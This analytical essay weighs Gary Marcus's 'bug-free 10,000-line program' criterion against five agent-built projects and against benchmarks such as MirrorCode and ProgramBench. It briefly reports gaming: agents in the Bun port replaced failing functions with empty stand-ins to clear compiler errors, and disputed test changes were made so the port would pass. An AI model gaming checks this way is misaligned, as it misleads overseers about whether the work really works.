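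Rice's theorem allows for bug-free programs, and people can prove that many short programs have no bugs. But the theorem means that no automatic checker can give the right verdict on every program an AI system might submit. The judges have to examine each one, and for some they may not reach an answer.

One can only estimate how likely a program is to go wrong. In *Complementary validation*, Cook (2008) suggested thinking about the probability of error instead of its possibility. Testing and proof can both lower that probability, but neither brings it to zero, because people make mistakes in proofs too. He quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." If 3,000 randomly chosen orders all go through correctly, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one order in 1,000 goes wrong, provided that the test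 orders resemble real ones. The general rule, when every test passes, is that the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. A shop with 100,000 orders a year could still get dozens of them wrong.

### How many bugs people leave

The most common objection in 2022 was that human programmers don't meet the standard either. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten wrote that people can't consistently produce 10,000 bug-free lines from a natural-language specification, certainly not without testing. Another, a self-described "10X" engineer (one who does ten times as much work as an ordinary engineer), could do only one of Marcus's five tasks, the cooking, and believed that nobody had ever written bug-free code.

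In 1972 Dijkstra put forward a vision in which, well before the end of the decade, programmers would build the kind of systems that were then hardest to build, with a few percent of the labour, and the systems would be "virtually free of bugs". He thought that avoiding bugs would itself save labour, because programmers would not have to spend their time hunting for them.

*Code Complete*, Steve McConnell's handbook and the usual reference for defect densities, puts the industry average at about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software (second edition, 2004). It also gives figures for two groups that were more careful. Microsoft's applications division had about 0.5 defects per thousand lines in its released products, according to a 1992 source. Projects that used "cleanroom" development, which tries to prevent bugs instead of removing them later, got as low as 0.1.

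The Space Shuttle's software is the best-documented case of nearly perfect code. Fishman reported that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and that the last eleven had 17 errors between them. He estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have about 5,000. (McConnell lists the Shuttle software as having no defects in 500,000 lines, which is a little too generous.)

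The table applies these densities to a program of 10,000 lines. The last column uses the formula for the chance of no bugs, which assumes that bugs are independent.

| Software | Bugs per thousand lines | Bugs in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 1 to 25 | 10 to 250 | 0.005% or less |
| Microsoft applications, about 1992 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Best cleanroom projects | 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
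| Space Shuttle, last three versions | 0.002 | 0.02 | 98% |

These figures are old and count only the bugs that somebody found. A program with few users can appear to have few bugs because hardly anyone has tried it. The real bug densities are therefore higher, though it's hard to say by how much.

Still, the commenters were right about ordinary software. A typical professional program of this length has at least ten known bugs, and even Microsoft's programmers would have delivered a clean one less than once in a hundred attempts. But the claim that people cannot do it at all is too strong. If the Shuttle program had a single error, at least 41 of its 42 stretches of 10,000 lines had none that anyone knew of. This took about 260 people with a budget of $35 million a year, who had been working on essentially the same program for a long time and had those 40,000 pages of specifications, which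 a shopkeeper would not supply.

### Three readings

These ambiguities leave at least three readings that Marcus might have intended. On the strict reading, the program has no bugs. On the human-parity reading, it has no more bugs than a competent human team would leave in the same project. On the working-program reading, it does what the user asked in ordinary use but may have small faults. A 12,000-line booking system with three faults, each about as serious as misprinting the date on invoices issued on 29 February, fails on the first reading and passes on the other two. With 40 such faults, it would probably pass only on the third.

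Marcus's wording supports the strict reading. He wrote "bug-free", not "high-quality" or "as good as a professional's", and put "reliably" in front of it. He also complained in the letter about the lack of tools for writing verifiable code, which would be odd if a few bugs didn't matter.

It also fits his general view of what AGI is for. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus discusses a paper in which Apple researchers found that language models fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, once there are about eight discs. He concedes that many people fail at eight discs too, but argues that this is why we invented computers. In his view, AGI should combine human adaptiveness with a machine's reliability, and nobody should accept one that fails to "carry the one" just because people sometimes fail to. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which doesn't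 excuse a system with gigabytes of it.

In 2022, a commenter at Astral Codex Ten defended the coding task by suggesting that people struggle to write bug-free code for much the same reasons that they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers, and that a computer with even modest intelligence should have no trouble with either. This is a good reply to the complaint that the standard is unfair, because a machine need not get tired or forget what it wrote earlier in the program.

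But the comparison with multiplication fits only some bugs. Multiplication has a fixed procedure that always gives the right answer, and people get it wrong because they slip. Some bugs are also slips, like typing the sign for "50 or more" instead of "more than 50". Others arise because the programmer misunderstood what the shopkeeper wanted, or because neither of them thought of vouchers. More memory and more care would remove most of the slips, but a programmer with both still wouldn't know what an unmentioned rule should have been. Another commenter remarked that in much software development the hard part is communication and working out the requirements, not writing the code.

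The human-parity reading follows the rewritten question on Manifold. Its creator thought "bug-free" was silly and untestable, so he required instead that the AI's program of at least 10,000 lines have no more bugs than a human's. He pictures a consultant hired for a project of that size, and would accept a benchmark that lets both the human and the AI ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once. The AI only needs to handle the small and medium projects that a median programmer at a big technology company could, not highly secure code or an efficient compiler.

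There is good evidence that Marcus meant something like this. In the letter he defined AGI as having reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of human intelligence, so comparable reliability is enough. He ordered the five tasks by how much expertise they take, which would make little sense if no expert could do one of them. Marcus and Brundage also seem to have counted the coding task among their two expert-level tasks.

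Human programmers vary widely in how many bugs they leave in their code. A program that matched the industry average could have 100 bugs in 10,000 lines, and it would be strange to call that bug-free, while by the Shuttle programmers' standard even two would be too many. Bugs also differ in importance, and the creator of the Manifold question admits that he will weigh many small bugs against a few serious ones by his own impression of which program is better. The human-parity reading is easier to test than the strict one, but it needs a named team to compare with and a way to weigh the bugs.

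The working-program reading comes from a commenter at Astral Codex Ten, who charitably proposed that "bug-free" might mean free of catastrophic bugs that make the program essentially non-functional. One point in its favour is that Marcus's sentence mentions a non-expert user, who can judge a program only by using it. Another is that his other tasks allow some mistakes, since a competent cook may occasionally burn an onion. Also, when a reader asked Marcus and Brundage about films whose plots baffle even careful viewers, one of the two replied that they weren't expecting machines to be magic.

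People who write their own forecasting questions often choose a standard of this kind. The 2,000-line question on Manifold requires a program that compiles, runs and has an interface that a human can use. Its creator reserved the right to add requirements that the description implies, and promised to be extremely generous to the AI in close cases. *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (LordNPython, 2023), a Metaculus question about programs of at least 50,000 lines, required only that they be "working". Metaculus annulled the question a year later.

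But "working" isn't precise either. The commenter who replied to the charitable proposal said that he regularly used mostly functional software that was surprisingly non-functional in specific cases. This reading is also the least likely of the three, mainly because the word "bug-free" would add almost nothing. If Marcus had wanted a program that runs and is broadly useful, he could easily have said so, and in 2022 that would still have sounded like a bold thing to ask of AI.

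The choice between the other two readings may differ for the two wagers. In the Musk offer, Marcus's words and his views on reliability point to the strict reading, or at least to a standard well above that of ordinary professionals. Musk could have objected to this while settling the ground rules, but the two never settled them. The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet have broad discretion, and both signatories apparently regard the task as expert-level work. The judges will also know that they can't prove most programs completely bug-free, so they seem more likely to require something close to parity with a highly skilled human.

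## What large programs have coding agents built, and how much help did they have?

By October 2026, coding agents had written programs many times longer than the 10,000 lines that Marcus named. Five of these projects have detailed public accounts: a compiler, two web browsers and two ports. A port rewrites an existing program in another programming language, using the old program as the specification. The shortest of the five programs is twice as long as Marcus's figure, and the longest is at least a hundred times as long. But a programmer ran each project, and in three of them the agents could check their work against a program that already did the same job.

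Most of the figures come from the programs' builders. Two of them work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a third works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, so they have a reason to present the results favorably. Outsiders have checked some of the work, but more thoroughly in some cases than in others.

### A compiler, with another compiler to check it

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for C, an old and widely used programming language. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was new in February 2026, and wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only the standard library of Rust, the language they were writing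 in. Their compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as several widely used databases and the video game Doom. It also passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Carlini described the compiler he wanted. It would be written from scratch, compatible with GCC (the standard free C compiler), and able to compile Linux. He settled some of the design and left the details to the agents. This much fits Marcus's words about a natural-language specification quite well. But Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents left alone with poor tests will solve the wrong problem. He looked for good test suites, wrote scripts that tried the compiler on real software, and designed new tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, the agents often broke old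 features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

GCC became essential when the agents tried to compile Linux. All 16 kept fixing the same bug and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest. If that copy of Linux worked, the problem was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, he could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again. Halving the suspect files each time would find one troublesome file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Each agent could then work on a different bug. This method requires a working program to compare against, which someone who wants a booking system for a dental practice would not have.

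On Carlini's own account, the compiler fails the strict reading. It can't build every project, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The parts that assemble the finished program were still buggy, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. The compiler also needs GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke something else, much as in the game of whack-a-mole to which Marcus had compared the training of neural networks.

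Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI coding tools. Lattner thinks AI is automating the writing of code, which makes design and stewardship more important. The trade publication InfoQ titled its article *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). The "almost" seems fair because, although agents wrote the compiler, Carlini built the tests they used to check whether it worked.

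### Two browsers

A web browser has very detailed written standards to follow, but no single program that it must imitate. On 14 January 2026, Cursor reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it had set its agents to build a browser from scratch, and that they wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) interviewed Lin, the engineer behind the project, who recalled about 2,000 agents working at once at the peak. Planning agents divided up the work and other agents carried it out. Lin could stop a run once it had started, but he could not steer the agents.

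Two days after Cursor's post, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. Code that doesn't compile can't run, so that version failed even the working-program reading. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. Cursor had published a video but no build instructions or known working version. As embedding-shapes conceded, Cursor's post never claimed that the browser worked, but it gave that impression.

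The code soon improved. Willison reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he was able to build the browser and open a window once the project had build instructions. When Lin demonstrated it a week after the complaint, it displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the agents had switched that part off while still working on it.

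Lin said he deliberately allowed the errors, because 2,000 agents would spend much of their time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. He let them save small mistakes, which other agents usually repaired a few commits later, and he described the result as a stable rate of errors. This makes the failed check a little less damning. Lin thought the agents were making thousands of commits an hour at the peak, and at that pace 100 commits cover only a few minutes. Even so, a stable rate of errors is not what Marcus meant by "bug-free", and it is reasonable to expect anyone publishing a browser to choose a version that compiles.

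The second dispute is about how much existing code the agents used. Cursor's chief executive had described an engine built from scratch, with its own HTML parsing, styling, layout, text shaping, painting and system for running JavaScript. nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, found existing libraries for parsing HTML, parsing style rules and running JavaScript in the project's list of libraries. Willison's interview adds others for laying out pages, shaping text and drawing. Existing libraries therefore did at least part of almost every job the executive had listed.

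The agents had chosen nearly all of these libraries themselves, and Lin admitted that he had never told them how much to write on their own. One agent apparently added a JavaScript library rather than wait for others to finish the browser's own engine. The agents also wrote a lot of other code, so nindalf went too far in concluding that the browser merely calls code that people had written. Still, a panel would have to examine the bracketed words about libraries closely before accepting this program.

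Even the program's length is uncertain. Cursor put it at over a million lines, its chief executive at more than three million, and Willison at about 1.6 million. They may have counted at different times or included different files. The agents kept an altered copy of the layout library in the project, so they may not have written all of the lines.

The browser's specification was natural language of a sort. The project included copies of the official HTML, CSS and JavaScript standards, which many comments in the code cite. The agents also compared screenshots of pages with a sample of the correct result. A non-expert could point an agent to the same standards, but only because experts had already written them for all browser developers.

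The hype annoyed embedding-shapes so much that he or she built a rival browser in three days with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, as Willison reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). It has 20,000 lines, displays HTML and CSS, and uses no Rust libraries, although it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison tried it on his own blog and found it really impressive. Of the five projects, it is the closest in length to the coding criterion, and it meets the criterion's condition about libraries much better than Cursor's browser does. But opening a blog correctly is weak evidence that the browser is free of bugs, and a programmer was directing the agent.

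### Two ports

Ladybird is a free browser that has been in development for years. Its founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and Codex to port part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, from C++ to Rust (Kling 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). This part translates JavaScript into simpler instructions. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, when it would have taken him several months by hand.

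Kling says he decided what to port, in what order and what the new code should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. He then asked several models to look for mistakes. From the start he required the new version's output to match the old one's byte for byte. No results got worse on the 52,898 tests in the standard JavaScript suite or on Ladybird's own 12,461. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and checked that they gave the same output for all the JavaScript they processed.

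The press coverage adds little evidence, since heise online's *Ladybird browser integrates Rust with AI help* gives the project's own figures. It is more convincing that the new version later became the default and that in March Ladybird (2026) deleted the old one, roughly 20,000 lines of C++. People rarely delete working code unless they trust its replacement. LibJS probably comes closest of the five to "bug-free", at least in the sense that nobody has reported a difference from the original. But a version with identical output also has the original's bugs, so if the C++ version translated some rare line of JavaScript wrongly, the Rust version does too.

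The other port, of Bun, is far larger. Bun lets developers run JavaScript outside a browser and comes with many other tools. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers mostly manage memory themselves. Mistakes in managing memory had caused a steady stream of crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner wanted to move all 535,496 lines to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

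He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, which produced a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. About 64 agents worked at once. They finished a first draft in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of it worked.

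The agents next fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. Some got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds. The agents then worked on the tests, and the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually to zero. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

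Bun's existing tests made all this possible. The roughly 60,000 tests contain more than a million individual checks. Because they are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, they could run unchanged on both versions.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has included the Rust version since June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. Willison, in *9 posts tagged “bun”* (2026), searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. This confirms that the program works in daily use on a very large number of computers, but not that the port is free of bugs.

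Preparing the Rust port of Bun for general release took much longer than writing it. The stable release, announced in *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port had passed all its tests. Shortly before, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a disappointed user, listed the release dates Sumner had announced and missed, starting with 7 July. Piirainen also counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated account, though that number measures volume, not correctness. The delay isn't all due to the port, because the release also contained many new features.

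### What the tests missed in Bun

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original code put a necessary action inside a safety check. That check always runs in Zig, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the version developers use for testing, so the version users got skipped the action.

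In another case, an agent put in a temporary value with a comment that a later phase would replace it, but nobody did. The temporary value cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded that limit.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argued in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that if the tests were good enough to catch every mistake in a million lines of new code, the old code should not have had so many bugs. Kelley has fallen out with Sumner and is hardly neutral, but his argument is sound. The agents also checked the port by comparing the new files with the old ones, and Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but at least 19 mistakes still got through.

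Critics also complained that Bun's developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, as Techzine reported in *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner states that they didn't skip or delete any. Both could be true, since changing a test is different from skipping or deleting it, and there can be good reasons to change one. For example, one test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked that it returned an error. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory for each level and could read the file. It's hard to say how many of the changed tests were like this without checking each one.

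Further checks found more faults after the port had passed its tests. In the week of the merge, the developers fixed 36 security problems that an attacker could have reached, according to *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). They also began feeding automatically generated input to the parts of Bun that read files. By July they had done this 100 billion times, which led to about 15 repairs. It is unclear how many of these faults the agents introduced and how many they copied from the Zig code. They copied at least one, an error in counting the items in a list.

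### The five projects and the coding criterion

The lower half of the table takes the coding criterion phrase by phrase. "Bug-free" has the strict reading here.

| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | One-agent browser | LibJS port | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100,000 | Over 1 million | 20,000 | About 25,000 | About 780,000 |
| Time | 2 weeks | About 1 week | 3 days | 2 weeks | 11 days, then 14 weeks to stable release |
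| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 | 1 | Unknown | About 64 |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | Unknown | Unknown | About $165,000 |
| **More than 10,000 lines** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Not glued from libraries** | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| **From a natural-language specification or a non-expert user** | Partly | Partly | Unknown | No | No |
| **Bug-free** | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
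| **Reliably** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No project has a "yes" in all five lower rows, and the phrase about length is the only one that all five projects clearly satisfy. The compiler gets "partly" for its specification because Carlini described what he wanted in words but also supplied tests and GCC. Marcus's sentence doesn't cover such extras, so the compiler could get a "yes" if the judges allow them.

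The agents do better under the less demanding readings. The compiler and both ports pass the working-program reading, and the ports might also pass the human-parity reading. Sumner's three engineers would probably also have made mistakes in a year of translating half a million lines, perhaps more than 19. But they never did the translation, so there is no human result to compare with.

### Why a page from a shopkeeper is harder

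When a shopkeeper asks for a new program, there is no existing one to check its answers against, so bugs can survive in situations that nobody thought to test. A port avoids most of this problem because the agent can run the old and new versions on any input, even a random one, and treat any difference as a likely bug. Kling used every web page he visited as a test in this way.

Bun's developers did something similar in October, when they added a port of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, a program that looks for certain mistakes in code before it runs. It is unclear how much of it agents wrote. The port passed all 51,210 official checks, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, thought that tests of this kind weren't enough for such a complex program. His team therefore also compared the port's error messages with the original's, which they could do only because they had the original. They deliberately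 set up 72 popular projects wrongly and required each message to match in file, line, column and error code.

An agent porting an old program can also use it to find out what the new one should do. For example, an agent porting an online shop can check the old code to see whether a £55 order with a £10 voucher ships free. An agent working from the shopkeeper's page has to notice the question, then ask her or guess. Agents writing compilers and browsers can similarly consult the written standards for C and for web pages. Experts have spent decades finding awkward cases and writing the answers into these standards, though they are less complete than an existing program.

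Compilers and browsers are also familiar kinds of program. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Claude had presumably seen the code of several C compilers during training. Marcus was worried about rare cases, and many people have written C compilers. But most small businesses also want fairly ordinary software, such as a program for bookings or invoices, and probably only a handful of rules peculiar to the business would be unfamiliar.

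### The attempts that nobody publishes

The "reliably" row of the table is marked "unknown" throughout because we can't tell from these accounts how often such projects fail. Someone who spends $20,000 and gets a useless compiler has little reason to write about it. On 5 May, two days into the Bun port, Sumner played down the fuss about it and suggested that the new code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine. If the agents had got stuck that week, he probably wouldn't have published his long article about the port in July.

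Five published successes could come from six attempts or from 500. Even five successes in five attempts would not prove that a system is reliable, because one that succeeds only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Carlini is a partial exception, because he reported how older models did on the same task. Earlier versions of Claude Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real-world project. These results are evidence of progress, but they don't give a success rate for any model. Controlled benchmarks are a better guide to reliability because they also record failures.

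### How far past 10,000 lines

Still, one success is enough to show that something is possible, and these would have astonished most people in 2022, when AlphaCode could write about 75 lines at most. Carlini's compiler is ten times as long as the 10,000 lines that Marcus named, and the Bun port is 78 times as long (or 54 times, going by the Zig original). One of Marcus's readers pointed out that a compiler is also much harder to write than a typical 10,000-line program for a small business. Both projects used well under the $1 million of computing that Marcus and Brundage suggested for each task, and the compiler appears to fit easily within their ten person-weeks.

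Even people with reservations were surprised by what coding agents could do. Carlini had not expected this to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026, and it left him uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. Kelley, despite his criticism, admitted that he hadn't thought the technology was ready for the Bun port.

The rate of known regressions was also low, at 19 in 780,000 lines, or roughly one per 40,000 lines. If they were spread independently, about 78% of 10,000-line stretches would contain none. But this counts only new mistakes found by July, before the stable release, and leaves out bugs carried over from the Zig code. The old code had many bugs, and Bun's developers say version 1.4 fixed more than 2,900 issues in all. The density of all bugs in the program is therefore much higher than the 0.02 per thousand lines for known regressions.

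Paul Dix, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doesn't think the Bun port was simple just because the agents had a reference to compare against. He thinks AI can write a highly complex program and refine it until it works, if someone can direct the agents properly and build a system for verifying the program. Carlini, Sumner and Kling could do both. A shopkeeper would have to leave the verification to the agents, and could direct them only by saying what she wants and what seems wrong when she tries the program.

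## How do agents do when whole programs face hidden tests?

Benchmarks largely avoid the problem of unpublished failures, because their developers choose the tasks in advance and count every attempt. In the most relevant ones, an agent writes a whole program without seeing the tests it will have to pass. On one, the best model of June 2026 passed every test on 56% of the tasks, but no model finished any of the largest programs. On another, published in May 2026, none of the nine models finished any of the 200 programs.

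### How MirrorCode works

METR and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, created MirrorCode. METR also paid for it, as Rein noted in *MirrorCode* (2026). In MirrorCode, the agent must write a new program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The 25 existing programs all run from the command line, where the user types a command and the program responds in text. They range from small utilities to tools for biologists and interpreters for programming languages.

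According to Epoch AI, the agent gets the original program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. If the program prints calendars, for example, the agent can request September 1752, when Britain skipped eleven days, see whether the program leaves them out, and make its own version do the same. It can try any number of inputs and run the example tests on its own version at any time.

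The agent doesn't get the original's source code. It also has no internet access, so it can't look up the code or download other people's libraries. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from it.

To score a program, Epoch copies it to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, so the program can't pass its commands to the original. Epoch then runs hundreds or thousands of tests on it, drawn from the original's own test suite, real-world data and a language model's suggestions. The new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, and the agent solves the task only if its program passes every test.

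Hidden tests prevent an agent from passing by storing the right answer to every test in a table and looking it up. Epoch also told some agents to cheat, and none succeeded under the current set-up.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives agents unusually large budgets. It notes that many coding benchmarks spend only about $1 to $10 on a task, even one that would take a person weeks. A single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

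### Which programs the agents rebuilt

Each MirrorCode task pairs a program with a language to write it in, so a model can succeed with a program in one language and fail in another. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes, but none rebuilt any of the large ones.

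Epoch's best-known example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, according to a footnote on Epoch's page. They failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes the dates in a tree. This counts as a failure under MirrorCode's own rule, although Epoch writes that the model "solved" the task and the newsletter Import AI (2026) repeated this.

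A better example is a program that converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. It follows CommonMark, a written standard that defines the correct output for any input. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, recorded before MirrorCode's full release, Tom Adamczewski, who led the benchmark's development, called this the hardest task that AI could definitely do. The original program has about 16,000 lines. This seems to be the clearest case of an agent rebuilding a program of more than 10,000 lines and passing every test, although the agent's version may be shorter than the original.

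Pkl, a programming language from Apple, is several times larger. Import AI gives its length as 61,000 lines, while Adamczewski put it at roughly 100,000. In his early experiments, agents made substantial progress on the hardest tasks but did not finish them with up to about a billion tokens. His best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens. They still had not succeeded by June, even though they had 19 days for one of the largest tasks.

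Estimates of how long the programs would take a human are much less certain than the test results. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives "weeks to months" for the hardest programs. Adamczewski said such figures were guesses because nobody had measured how long people take. He called his own estimate of several weeks for the CommonMark program extremely speculative.

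Progress has been fast. Epoch thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of the tasks, and nothing much harder than a calendar program. GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1. These costs are small compared with the $1 million of computing that Marcus and Brundage suggested for each task, which would pay for nearly 4,000 runs at the price of the gotree run.

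The June scores probably understate what agents can do now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Epoch also combines several software benchmarks into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on this index and GPT-6 Astra scores 164. But nobody can convert these points into a number of finished programs.

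Epoch has changed which programs count toward MirrorCode scores, so a lower percentage than in June need not mean a weaker model. The leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and uses the 15 medium and large ones, each in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. A model that could rebuild only small programs would now score zero. Every model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

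### Passing most tests and passing all of them

When an agent fails a MirrorCode task, its program typically still passes at least 90% of the tests. Such a program doesn't meet a "bug-free" criterion, so the only relevant figure is the share of programs that pass every test.

A program that passes 98% of 1,000 tests has a high score but isn't bug-free, because it still fails 20. If it handles a shop's orders, there are 20 known situations in which it charges the wrong amount, sends the wrong message or makes some other mistake.

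The table shows how high the average pass rate has to be before a program is likely to pass every test. It assumes 1,000 independent tests, each of which the program has the same chance of passing.

| Chance of passing each test | Average failures | Chance of passing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | About 1 in 600 million |
| 99% | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

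Real failures are not independent. One program might fail 20 tests because a single line prints dates in the wrong order, while another might fail 20 tests because of 20 separate bugs. The real chance of a perfect score is therefore higher than in the table, and the number of failed tests is a poor guide to the number of bugs. But a single failed test does show that the program has at least one bug, provided the test itself is right.

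Agents can improve from passing 90% of tests to passing 98% without producing any more programs that pass every test. The average pass rate can therefore make them seem closer to meeting the coding criterion than they are, while the number of programs that pass every test can hide their progress. That number is still the better measure of whether agents can write "bug-free" programs.

### ProgramBench

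*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much the same job as MirrorCode, but the agents did much worse. None of the nine models rebuilt any program completely, and the best one passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks, or about 6 of the 200 programs.

ProgramBench also gives the agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The 200 programs are open-source tools, 107 of them written in Rust and most of the rest in Go, C or C++. *SpecFirst* (2026) counts 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program, and lists 28 programs as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard.

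Several differences from MirrorCode help to explain the gap:

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Time limit | None | Six hours |
| Other limit | A billion tokens, except for large programs | 1,000 steps |
| Best model's share of tasks with every test passed | 56% | 0% |

The time limit alone would have stopped Opus 4.7 less than halfway through its work on gotree. The hidden tests also matter. In MirrorCode, an agent that misunderstands a command will probably see a visible test fail and can then correct the mistake. In ProgramBench, it has to find the misunderstanding itself by running the original program on the right input. The four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such experiments, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised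 50-task version of the benchmark.

Some of the originals are also very large, including the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for PHP, a language behind many websites. Programmers have worked on all three for more than twenty years. No human team could rebuild any of them in six hours, so failing to rebuild them isn't evidence that agents can't write a 10,000-line program. The failures on the 28 easy programs are more informative, but they show only what the models available in May could do in six hours without seeing examples of the tests they had to pass.

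The MirrorCode result is better evidence of what agents can do, while the ProgramBench result is a warning that their results depend heavily on the conditions. In ProgramBench, as in most work for a small business, the agent has no ready-made tests.

### Programs from a written description

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) is closer to what Marcus described. The agent starts with an empty folder and one requirements document in ordinary language, has no original program to run, and must produce a complete program that others can install. The benchmark scores the result only by running it, so well-written code that doesn't work gets no credit.

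However, the requirements document contains details that a non-expert could not have written. *Repo0* (2026), which proposes a method for designing large programs, points out that the document includes the original program's architecture and describes in detail how its parts are organised. A shopkeeper can say that she needs to take orders and print invoices, but not which module should calculate the tax or which others may call it.

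Other benchmarks vary in how much of this help they give the agent. In Commit0, the agent gets the files, the structure and the definition of every function, and only has to write the missing code. RepoCraft starts from high-level requirements and reveals much less about how the original was built. Of the benchmarks that *Repo0* compares, RepoCraft seems closest to a non-expert's request, although a list of requirements is more organized than most conversations with a customer.

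A detailed design makes the agent's work easier by leaving it fewer decisions, but it also makes fair testing possible. If a test calls a function named `add_order`, the agent has to know that name. Given only a shopkeeper's description, it could reasonably choose `create_order`, and a correct program would fail the test. MirrorCode and ProgramBench avoid this problem by testing only what the program prints, so the agent can organise the code in any way.

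### How far a perfect score can be trusted

On average, the ProgramBench tests run 79.7% of the lines of the original program. An agent could get some of the behaviour in the remaining fifth completely wrong without failing a test.

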